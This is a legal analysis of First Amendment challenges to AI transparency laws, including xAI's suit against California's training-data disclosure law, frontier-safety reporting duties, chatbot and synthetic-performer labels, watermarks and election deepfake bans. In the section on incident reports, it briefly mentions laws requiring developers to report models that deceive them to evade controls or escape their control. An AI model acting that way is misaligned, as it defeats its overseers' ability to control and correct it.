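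The same court, the Ninth Circuit, was more lenient in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) toward an Oregon law that makes drug companies report certain price increases to a state agency. The agency publishes the reports, though it may withhold trade secrets. Morgan (2026) points out in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that Oregon asks for a narrative explanation of every major factor behind an increase, including nonfinancial ones. The trade association PhRMA won in the trial court. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were commercial speech because they contained economic information about particular products on the market. It did not choose between the two lower tests because the law passed *Central Hudson*.

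Neither an explanation of a price increase nor a moderation policy is a bare fact. The rulings are easier to reconcile by looking at what the companies had to explain. Oregon asked drug companies about their own commercial decisions, while California asked internet companies to judge other people's lawful speech.

### *xAI v. Bonta*

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that the developer has released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and that Californians can use. The developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind the system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics, which include:

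- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number and types of data points, for which general ranges are enough;
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- any cleaning or modification of the data, and its purpose;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
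- whether the developer used synthetic data, which other software has generated.

The law does not require developers to hand over the datasets or their source code. It exempts systems for security, aircraft operations and national security.

#### The company's case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow, since a "high-level summary" could mean "100 words or 100 pages". Its First Amendment argument, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), had three steps.

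1. The law is content-based, because it tells the company what to write about.
2. It also discriminates by viewpoint. The exemptions let developers of military or aviation models stay silent but not developers of creative-writing models, and a legislative analysis mentioned data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". By exposing the data, xAI argued, California hoped to influence what models say.
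3. The law fails even intermediate scrutiny, because ordinary users learn little from a list of datasets. They care how a model performs, and developers already publish test results in documents called model cards. Competitors, by contrast, could use the list to copy a successful model.

The second step is the weakest, because a national-security exemption depends on what a system is for, and developers of military models don't share a particular opinion. The third is much stronger, because it concerns the evidence a state must produce under any heightened test.

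#### The March 2026 ruling

Judge Jesus Bernal of the US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people decide which model to use. For example, someone with a medical question might want to know whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. The remark about biases came from a labour group's argument for the bill, not from a legislator, and nothing in the law's text regulated models' output. Bernal wrote that some users might choose a model for its politics and were entitled to do so.

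He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer*. He might have been "inclined" to find the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and this law was even further from that setting. His caution is hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, in which the Ninth Circuit had already held that *Zauderer* does not depend on deception.

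Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. But he accepted that further evidence might show the summaries were of little use or that the law demanded more than necessary. The company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", which was not enough for an injunction.

An appeals court could object to how Bernal treated the lack of evidence. He wrote that the information before him was insufficient and counted that against xAI, but the state has to justify its law under *Central Hudson*. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), which concerned a federal law on sexual material online, the Supreme Court held the government to its burden of proof even at the preliminary stage. California can reply that a company must first show concretely how a law affects its speech. Bernal also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations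 and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

#### The appeal

xAI appealed. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered that the law serves an important interest in giving the public information, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

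Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, gives the fullest defence of the law. It urges the court to apply *Zauderer* and compares the summaries to an ingredient list. xAI says *Stolfi* does not help California, because Oregon's companies reported to an agency, while AB 2013 makes developers address the public. The nonprofit replies that Oregon publishes the reports anyway. It also reports that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients at the hearing, while arguing that the data were trade secrets.

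xAI relies on two of the twelve topics in particular, the ones that ask how the data further the system's "intended purpose" and why the developer cleaned them. Those come closest to asking for an opinion. The nonprofit answers that nobody argues about why developers clean data. That is true of removing duplicates. It is less true of filtering out hateful or sexual text, where a developer's account of its purpose could reveal a view about which speech is harmful, much as in *X Corp.* A court that accepted xAI's point could still block those two items for xAI and leave the rest of the law in force.

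The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues that people need information about AI systems as citizens, not just as consumers, because a few companies control what the public knows about how these systems work. That may well be the better reason for the law, but it is risky for California to emphasise in court, because the summaries look less like commercial speech the more they serve public debate.

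The appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in November 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. The judges could affirm on the narrow ground that xAI produced too little evidence, which would have little bearing on other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes lawyers and advocates who expect California to win but fear a broad ruling for xAI.

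### The case for strict scrutiny

xAI presented its general theory to the Supreme Court in March 2026, when PhRMA asked the justices to review *Stolfi*, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), the company argued that courts should apply strict scrutiny whenever a law makes a silent company speak. In its view, lower standards apply only when a company is already proposing a transaction, and *Zauderer* applies only when the company's advertising would otherwise mislead.

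The Supreme Court has never squarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The nonprofit's brief cites *Moody*, the 2024 social media case, in which the Court mentioned *Zauderer* when discussing duties to explain moderation decisions. But the Court sent the cases back without deciding whether those duties were valid, and Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*.

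xAI's definition of commercial speech is open to more doubt. It quotes a 2001 decision, *United States v. United Foods*, as defining the category as speech that does no more than propose a transaction. The full sentence says that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. Nor can the company's reluctance to speak be decisive, since no drug company wants to list side effects. xAI's own brief concedes that *Zauderer* may cover health and safety warnings because of their long history.

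xAI's best argument is that *Stolfi* sets no limit on required disclosures. Under *Stolfi*, a required statement is commercial if it helps consumers make informed decisions, and the state's interest in informed decisions then justifies the requirement, so almost any fact about a company could pass. xAI's brief suggests that a state could demand to know how Hermès chooses which customers may buy its handbags, or what is in Coca-Cola's secret formula. The Ninth Circuit says that mere consumer curiosity is not enough, but xAI sees no difference between curiosity and an interest in useful information.

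A court could limit what companies must disclose by asking who would use each item and for what decision. Some parts of AB 2013 would do well under that test. A description of a diagnostic tool's medical training data would clearly be useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy it, and a publisher may want to know whether a model could expose it to copyright claims. It is harder to say what anyone would do with the date a developer first used a dataset.

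xAI also points out that courts would probably apply strict scrutiny if Oregon forbade drug companies to explain their prices, and it asks why forcing them to explain should be easier. *Riley* did treat compelled speech and compelled silence as equivalent, but it did so for fully protected speech. *Zauderer* rejected the comparison for advertising, because a duty to add a fact leaves the advertiser free to say everything else. That answer works for AB 2013 except where the required fact is valuable only while it is secret. The trade-secret claim, which rests on the Constitution's ban on taking property without compensation, is the more natural way to raise that problem.

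If courts applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, they would probably strike it down. xAI has already named alternatives to the law, such as reports from outside testers, and California would struggle to prove that none of them would work.

The Supreme Court may settle part of this dispute. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for PhRMA's petition, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, Petitioner v. Sean O'Day* (2026), shows that the Court requested a response after Oregon declined to file one. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan, who works for the Washington Legal Foundation and wants Oregon to lose, writes that the Court hears about 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes that request. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), the question is whether a reporting requirement gets intermediate scrutiny, and passes it,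 simply because it corrects "information asymmetries" about a product. A ruling for PhRMA on that question would remove much of the basis for Bernal's decision.

### Safety frameworks and incident reports

Laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, require different information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days.

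New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. It adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

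Each of these laws combines several duties, and a court could uphold one and block another.

| Duty | Example | Closest ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a fact about the product | AB 2013: whether the data include personal information | *CTIA* | Good under *Zauderer*, fair under *Central Hudson* |
| Publish the company's own policy | SB 53: the safety framework | *X Corp.*, on existing terms of service | Fairly good, if a court sees a link to sales |
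| Publish an opinion about risk | SB 53: summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Unsettled |
| Report an event to an agency | RAISE: incident reports within 72 hours | *Stolfi* | Good |
| Submit to an outside audit | SB 315: annual audits | No close ruling | Probably good for the audit, less certain for publishing its findings |

#### Published frameworks

A safety framework resembles the terms of service that the court in *X Corp.* thought might be commercial speech, because the developer describes its own practices in its own words. The largest developers already publish such frameworks. xAI released one on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. A company that has published a framework keeps its right to stop, but it will find it harder to argue that a duty to publish is a heavy burden.

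A challenger would reply that SB 53 requires developers to adopt a policy on a risk the state has defined, not just disclose a policy they already have. In the 2024 *NetChoice* case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made companies give opinions on a risk and act to reduce it, which is roughly what SB 53 does.

California's best answer is that the two laws address different harms. The online child-safety law addressed lawful content that might upset or mislead a child. SB 53 addresses risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control, which a developer can assess without judging anyone's political or moral views. The distinction is not perfect, because a model can contribute to a weapon by answering questions about it. But whether an answer would help someone build a weapon is a technical question, and a state has far more room to regulate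 the risk of mass death than the risk of offence.

Safety frameworks have a different weakness under the commercial-speech test, which is their weaker link to a transaction. Training-data summaries help customers choose a product, but a pandemic started with a model's help would mostly harm people who never bought anything. The safety laws do serve a stronger public purpose than the training-data laws. If a court decided that a framework was not commercial speech, California would have a compelling interest, but it would still have to explain why developers must publish their frameworks when they could give them only to the agency.

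Unlike AB 2013, SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. This weakens any claim that the law requires more disclosure than necessary.

#### Reports to an agency

Governments routinely require businesses to file factual reports, such as tax returns and notices of workplace accidents, and companies seldom challenge these requirements as compelled speech. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* notes that the court in *Stolfi* found that the rules for direct public disclosure did not neatly fit government reporting requirements. Similarly, the Court in *Riley* suggested that North Carolina could publish the financial forms that fundraisers filed with the state, which would inform donors without making the fundraisers deliver the message.

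Incident reports fit this framework well when they describe an event, such as a theft of a model's weights that led to someone's injury. SB 53 also exempts them from California's public-records law. The law requires developers to report a model that deceives them to evade their controls, if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. That requirement calls for more interpretation, and engineers could disagree about whether an episode qualifies, but their disagreement would be about a machine's behaviour rather than a public controversy.

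SB 53 also makes large developers send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential opinions, like the reports in the 2024 *NetChoice* case, so confidentiality alone would not protect the requirement from a First Amendment challenge. The state would have to argue that judging physical danger is different from judging speech.

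### Drafting a disclosure law

Sokhansanj and Arnold give legislators three main pieces of advice. A disclosure law should require facts instead of judgments. The facts should concern an AI product and how it is developed or used, especially where they help users evaluate the product. The law should not make a company adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Requiring a company to disclose where its training data came from is therefore safer than requiring it to say whether the data are biased.

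Under this advice, AB 2013 would require developers to report what they removed when cleaning their data, rather than why they cleaned it. A safety law would let developers use their own categories of risk, or require them to report which tests they ran and the results. A developer can report that a model scored 60 percent on a test of virology knowledge without saying whether the model is dangerous.

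*Central Hudson* gives legislators another reason to record, before passing a bill, who will use each item of information and how. Bernal identified some uses himself, but he left open whether evidence would support them, and another judge may be less willing to identify uses the legislature did not record. A legislature could also allow redactions and have companies send the most sensitive material only to an agency.

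Following the advice makes safety legislation less informative. The disclosure rules that are easiest to defend in court cover facts such as dataset sizes and test scores, which give most readers little idea of whether a model is dangerous. The developer's own assessment would be more useful to them, but a duty to publish it is also the easiest to attack. A state could make the developer publish its test results and send its conclusions to the agency. Agency officials could then publish a warning in the government's own name, which requires no special justification under the First Amendment.

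## Labels on AI output and bots that must identify themselves

Some laws require developers to post a summary of their training data on their websites. Others require disclosure in the output itself, as a line in a chat window, a caption on an advertisement or data hidden in an image file. People are more likely to come across a label there, but it also changes the message a person or company was trying to express.

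### What the laws require

The main laws come from California and New York.

| Law | Who has to speak | What triggers the duty | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law | Anyone using a bot online | Intent to deceive, to sell something or sway a vote | July 2019 |
| SB 243 (California) | Operators of companion chatbots | A reasonable person would think the bot is human, or the user is a known minor | January 2026 |
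| New York's synthetic-performer law | Advertisers who know about the performer | A computer-made person appears in the advertisement | June 9, 2026 |
| SB 942 (California), as amended by SB 1000 | Developers of generative AI systems | The system creates or alters an image, audio or video | August 2, 2026 |
| SB 1050 (California) | Whoever makes and places the advertisement | A synthetic performer appears prominently | January 2027 |
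| AB 1609 (California) | Companies with over $500 million in revenue | A customer would probably think a service chatbot is human | January 2027 |

Under California's bot law, as published in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, hiding a bot's artificial identity is unlawful only if the person using it also means to deceive someone "about the content of the communication". So a campaign could probably legally run undisclosed bots that argue sincerely for its candidate. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have amended the law, but a committee shelved it in August 2025.

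The newer chatbot laws do not depend on intent. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that a companion chatbot is artificial whenever a reasonable person would be misled. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply that test and excludes bots used only for customer service. AB 1609, which the governor signed in September 2026, covers many of those bots.

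No court appears to have ruled on any of these six laws. The law firm Croke Fairchild knew of no major suit against the New York law at the end of August, but considers the law a natural candidate for a compelled-speech challenge (*New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect*, 2026). The trade association NetChoice has brought many suits over internet laws. In November 2026, the case list on its website included four against warning labels on social media and apparently none against a label on AI output.

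### Telling people they are talking to a machine

The most useful authority for requiring bots to identify themselves is a footnote in *Riley*, the charity-fundraising case, in which the Supreme Court noted that North Carolina could still make paid fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. Charitable appeals have full First Amendment protection, so the footnote suggests that requiring a short statement about who is speaking can be valid even outside commercial speech. The decision did not depend on that point, and Justice Antonin Scalia declined to join the footnote, so a lower court could give it little weight.

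A notice that a chatbot is artificial resembles a notice that a fundraiser is paid. Each is a short, true statement that prevents a mistake the listener might make.

AB 1609 is the easiest of the chatbot laws to defend. Customer service concerns goods that the company sells, and the notice describes the company's own service, so a court would probably apply *Zauderer*. The law also forbids companies to claim that a service chatbot is human (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026). That ban is easy to defend because the government may prohibit misleading commercial speech outright.

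Companion chatbots are a harder case, since a conversation about grief or football proposes no transaction. An operator could argue that the notice interrupts fully protected speech. California would answer that the notice describes a product, much like a label on a package. If the court disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, the notice would still have a fair chance of surviving, because a public information campaign could warn people about chatbots in general but could not tell a user that the companion they are talking to is a machine.

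When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and to take a break, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. An operator would have a better First Amendment case against the break reminder, because it gives the state's advice about how much to use the product, while the reminder that the chatbot is artificial states a fact.

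The voting clause of California's bot law is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it compels disclosure in political speech. Its trigger also resembles the definition of a political sign that the Supreme Court called content-based in *Reed*. The intent requirements help the state because they make the offence resemble fraud, although fraud also requires a victim who relied on the lie. California could make the trigger content-neutral by deleting the references to sales and votes. But the law would then cover a bot that posts poems, and the state would have to explain why readers of poems need the label.

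### Performers who do not exist

New York's law applies to a computer-made figure that the advertiser intends to pass for a human performer and that nobody would recognise as a particular real person. The New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025) sets the penalty at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. It exempts audio advertisements. It also exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if the performer appears in the advertisement much as in the work itself.

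This is close to the setting of *Zauderer* because the advertiser is already proposing a sale and the state makes it add a fact about its own advertisement. California's SB 1050, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), suggests the five-word label "no human performer is depicted". The legislature declared that it intends the label to be "a purely factual commercial disclosure". Courts decide for themselves whether it is, but the state can cite the legislature's accompanying findings about deceived consumers.

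A challenger could rely on *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), which also involved a label about how a product was made. Vermont required shops to identify milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. Federal regulators had found no significant difference between that milk and other milk, and the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, held that consumers' curiosity could not justify the label. An advertiser could similarly argue that a jacket is the same whether a person or an AI-generated figure models it.

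New York can reasonably reply that the synthetic figure is often part of the sales pitch. A synthetic model does not show how a jacket hangs on a real body, and a synthetic "customer" has never used the product. The Second Circuit has since confined *Amestoy* to cases where the state has no interest beyond consumer curiosity. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld country-of-origin labels on meat under *Zauderer*.

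The reply is weaker for figures that contribute nothing to the pitch. Croke Fairchild notes that New York's law does not distinguish featured performers from extras, and leaves open whether an AI-generated hand wearing a watch counts. SB 1050 largely avoids this problem by covering only performers who demonstrate the product, deliver the message or react to it.

California has a different weakness in its legislative history. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored SB 1050, and the bill's author, Angelique Ashby, said that undisclosed performers threaten "California's entertainment workforce", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *False advertising* (2026). A challenger could argue that the label is meant to protect actors' jobs by making synthetic advertisements less attractive. Protecting jobs is a lawful aim, but it has little to do with what a shopper needs to know, so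 the state would do better to defend the label as a way to prevent deception.

### Marks hidden in the file

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, originally required large developers to offer users an optional visible label and to put a hidden mark in every image, audio file or video. SB 1000, signed on September 30, 2026, removed the visible option and kept the hidden mark. It also extended the law from systems with over a million monthly users to any generative system open to Californians. CalMatters (2026) carries the text. The mark must give, directly or through a link:

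- the developer's name;
- the name and version of the system;
- the time and date;
- a unique identifier;
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

Developers must also provide or link to a free tool that reads the marks. Small edits such as cropping and sharpening do not trigger the duty, and the law does not require marks in text.

The law compels the developer, not the user, to speak, and the developer states only technical facts about its own system. The hidden mark does not change how the user's picture looks. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, compares the mark to a "nutrition list", according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make a driver display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate.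 A hidden mark is much more like the plate's registration number, which identified the car without expressing an opinion and which the driver did not object to.

A rule that covers every AI image, whatever it shows, also has a content-neutral trigger. The legislature's findings are less helpful to the state because they justify the law as a way of "combating misinformation and disinformation", which is a concern about what images make people believe. The state could give safer reasons, such as letting buyers, editors and archives check where a file came from.

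Hidden marks reach fewer people than visible ones. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to dropping the visible option because it is the quickest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Becker's reason for dropping it was that visible labels imply that labeled content is suspect and all other content is authentic, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

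The committee's analysis also contains evidence that a challenger could use. Screenshots and file compression can strip a watermark, and someone can discredit a genuine photograph by running it through a generator that adds one. A challenger could argue that such a mark does not directly advance the state's interest. California would probably defeat that argument under an intermediate test, since a measure can be useful without stopping every forger. A challenger may have a stronger argument about the burden on small developers. A hobbyist who puts an image generator online now has the same duties as OpenAI and faces a penalty of $5,000 for each day of violation.

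### Why a health warning is harder to defend

California's AB 56 goes well beyond requiring a factual label. From January 2027, social media platforms must show a warning to users they have not reasonably determined to be adults. The warning attributes to the US Surgeon General the view that social media is associated with significant harm to mental health and "has not been proven safe for young users". It appears at the start of each day's use. After three hours it appears again, filling at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds with no option to skip, and it repeats after every further hour.

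NetChoice sued in October 2026 to block California's social media warning law, as Bilyk (2026) reported in *No 1st Amend exception for CA*. It argues that the state may not force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, calls such warnings subjective and expects them to fail.

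A bot notice and AB 56 both make a company add words it would rather leave out, but a court is likely to treat them differently. Anyone can verify that a chatbot is a machine, while researchers disagree about whether social media harms young people and how many it harms. Attributing the AB 56 warning to the Surgeon General makes it literally true, but that may not be enough. In the glyphosate case, California proposed a label that attributed the cancer finding to an international agency and added that US regulators disagreed. The Ninth Circuit still held in 2023 that the state could not compel it.

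The warning's size is also a problem, because the same court rejected San Francisco's soda warning partly for its size, and that warning took up far less space.

Two Fifth Circuit rulings from March 2024 suggest which warnings the government can require. The court upheld graphic federal warnings on cigarette packets under *Zauderer*, finding that the images and text conveyed facts about the effects of smoking. Two weeks earlier, it had blocked a provision of Texas's age-check law that required pornographic sites to call their material "potentially biologically addictive", because the claim was too contentious. The Supreme Court later reviewed that law's age checks but not its warnings. The link between smoking and cancer was long settled, while the evidence of harm from social media is far from settled.

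Officials who defend warning laws describe the warnings as facts about a product. California joined a brief by 18 attorneys general defending Colorado's "fact-based notices", according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). A court had already blocked the Colorado law, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*, and the case is now in the Tenth Circuit. NetChoice also sued Minnesota over a law that requires a warning to every user on every visit, according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

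New York may have a somewhat better defence in the suit NetChoice filed in November. Its law concerns addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*), so the state can say it is warning about design, not about what people post. It still has to show that the claim of harm is settled enough to count as uncontroversial.

A state that required chatbots to warn of damage to mental health would face the same difficulty. Requiring a notice that chatbots can make mistakes would be much safer legally, because nobody disputes that they can and many companies already display such a notice.

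### Anonymity, art and satire

In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The Court held that freedom of speech protects an author's decision to remain anonymous, much as it protects decisions about what to include in the text.

A bot notice does not name anyone, so it can coexist with *McIntyre*'s protection of anonymous speech, but enforcing the notice requirement could still threaten anonymity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed an early version of the California bot law that would have made platforms investigate reports of unlabeled bots, because people wrongly reported might have had to reveal their identities to prove they were human. The legislature removed that provision, and the enacted law puts the duty on whoever uses the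 bot and imposes none on platforms.

Hidden marks could expose anonymous speakers. The unique identifier and the time of creation do not reveal a user's name, but a developer that keeps account records could match an identifier to a customer, and a court could order it to do so. SB 1000 bars the verification tool from displaying personal information without consent, but its privacy limits mostly apply to that tool. Someone who publishes satirical pictures of a governor under a pseudonym would have reason to worry. A legislature could reduce the risk by allowing identifiers that refer to the system instead of the individual file, or by limiting how long developers keep the records.

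Disability Rights California raised a related objection, telling legislators that some people with ALS or cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of their own. Marking those voices, it said, would present human speech as synthetic and might disclose a disability. The legislature exempted systems designed mainly as assistive technology until 2029. After that, the mark must indicate whether the system is assistive technology, which could disclose the disability to anyone who checks the file.

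A visible label can ruin the work of artists and satirists. A parody often depends on a moment of doubt before the audience sees the joke, and a caption removes that doubt. Since the work is not commercial speech, *Zauderer* would not apply, and a duty to add the caption would probably face strict scrutiny. Legislatures can avoid this conflict in three ways. They can confine visible labels to advertising, as New York does, and exempt promotion for expressive works. They can let the artist place a small notice in the credits or the description, where it does not crowd out the message. Or they can require hidden marks, which leave the joke intact for anyone who does not look for them. The conflict is harder to avoid with political media, because the state usually wants voters to see the label.

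### Do labels change what people believe?

Under any test stricter than the most lenient one, a state has to show that a label serves its purpose, and the experimental evidence that labels do so is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told participants at random that an AI model had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. The messages moved views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

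*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi 2024) describes two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. A challenger to a labeling law could cite this result to argue that even an accurate label can harm truthful speech.

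A state that defends a label as protection against persuasion would therefore have a weak record, at least for written arguments. It would do better to defend the label as information that people are entitled to use as they like. The strongest evidence for that approach is an older study. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) examined sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human staff, but disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Customers have since become more used to AI, so the effect may be smaller today. A company could argue that the lost sales are a heavy burden. But the state could also use the result to answer the objection from *Amestoy*, because customers who change their decision when they learn a fact are not merely curious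 about it.

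## Election deepfake laws

An election deepfake law usually combines a ban with a label. It forbids people to publish a realistic fake of a candidate close to an election, but excuses them if they attach a disclaimer. Texas passed the first such law in 2019, and about 28 states had one by the end of 2025. Most of the laws have four parts:

- A time window. Montana's law, for example, covers the 60 days before voting starts.
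- A subject, normally a candidate shown saying or doing something that never happened.
- A harmful intent or a likely harm. Michigan requires both an intent to damage a candidate's reputation or prospects and a reasonable likelihood of doing so.
- A disclaimer that makes the fake lawful. Minnesota's law is unusual in not having one.

Federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana have considered whether such laws violate the First Amendment, and all three ruled against the state.

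| Law | When it applies | Required state of mind | Does a label excuse the fake? | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | 120 days before an election, and 60 days after it for some fakes | Knowledge and malice | Only for satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Unconstitutional, August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | From February of each even-numbered year to the general election | Recklessness | Yes | Unconstitutional, January 2026 |
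| Montana, SB 25 | 60 days before voting starts | Negligence in distributing a fake made to injure or deceive | Yes | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 |
| Minnesota | From 90 days before a party convention, or once absentee voting starts | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent to injure a candidate or influence an election | No | Still in force, with no ruling on its constitutionality |

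### Lies about politics

The rulings rest on older cases about false speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, told a public meeting in 2007 that he had won the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the armed forces. In *United States v. Alvarez*, the Supreme Court threw out his conviction by 6 votes to 3, but no opinion had a majority. Four justices applied a test close to strict scrutiny. They reasoned that the press had already ridiculed Alvarez and that the government could protect the honour of the medals in other ways, such as a public database of recipients that would expose other impostors.

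Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan agreed with the result but applied a form of intermediate scrutiny. Lower courts often follow the narrowest opinion on the winning side, so a state could argue that intermediate scrutiny governs laws against lies. That argument would help a state less in defending a law against election lies than one against lies about medals. Breyer wrote that political lies are more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is also more dangerous because it could change the election result. Justice Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the conviction, also warned that on matters of public concern "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth".

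The other foundation is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters that contained several errors, and a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 in damages. The Supreme Court reversed, establishing the rule that officials suing for defamation must prove a knowing or reckless falsehood. The Court also rejected the idea that anyone can libel the government itself.

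*Sullivan* leaves states some room to regulate deepfakes. An official can still win damages by proving that someone knowingly lied about him, and a fabricated recording of a candidate taking a bribe is a lie about a person. But the case also requires a minimum level of fault from the speaker. Montana's law falls below that minimum because it uses a negligence standard, covering anyone who "knew or should have known" that the material was a deepfake.

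Judges usually prefer that people answer false political speech with more speech, an approach called counterspeech. Justice Louis Brandeis gave the classic statement of this idea in *Whitney v. California* (1927), but he said more speech is the remedy only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. States rely on that condition to defend their deepfake laws, because a fake can appear the night before an election.

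Long before AI, several states punished campaign lies of any kind. Federal appeals courts ruled against such laws in Minnesota in 2014, Ohio in 2016 and North Carolina in 2023. A state defending a deepfake law therefore has to explain why a false video deserves harsher treatment than a false leaflet.

### California's ban

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which a synthetic Kamala Harris calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two bills. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deceptive media, and AB 2655 applied to the platforms that host it.

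Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 in October 2024. He treated the law as plainly content-based, partly because whether speech was lawful depended on whether it was true. He also thought the law reached far beyond serious deception. An AI-generated estimate of voter turnout, for instance, might count as false content that undermines confidence in an election.

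In his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California added findings that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it targeted only harmful fakes, and by speaker, because it set easier rules for candidates and broadcasters. He also found the harm standard too vague to follow. For example, an AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel other voters, so whether it harms the campaign depends on who sees it. When Mendez asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, California's lawyer took no position.

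#### The alternatives

Mendez took the danger to elections seriously, partly because the legislature had cited real incidents, including the fake Biden call in New Hampshire. But California had not ruled out less restrictive measures, and he named several:

- existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement;
- a ban limited to false speech that actually interferes with, coerces or intimidates voters;
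- a ban limited to checkable facts about voting, such as the date or place;
- a right to sue limited to candidates who had actually suffered harm;
- public education, fact-checking and replies from other speakers.

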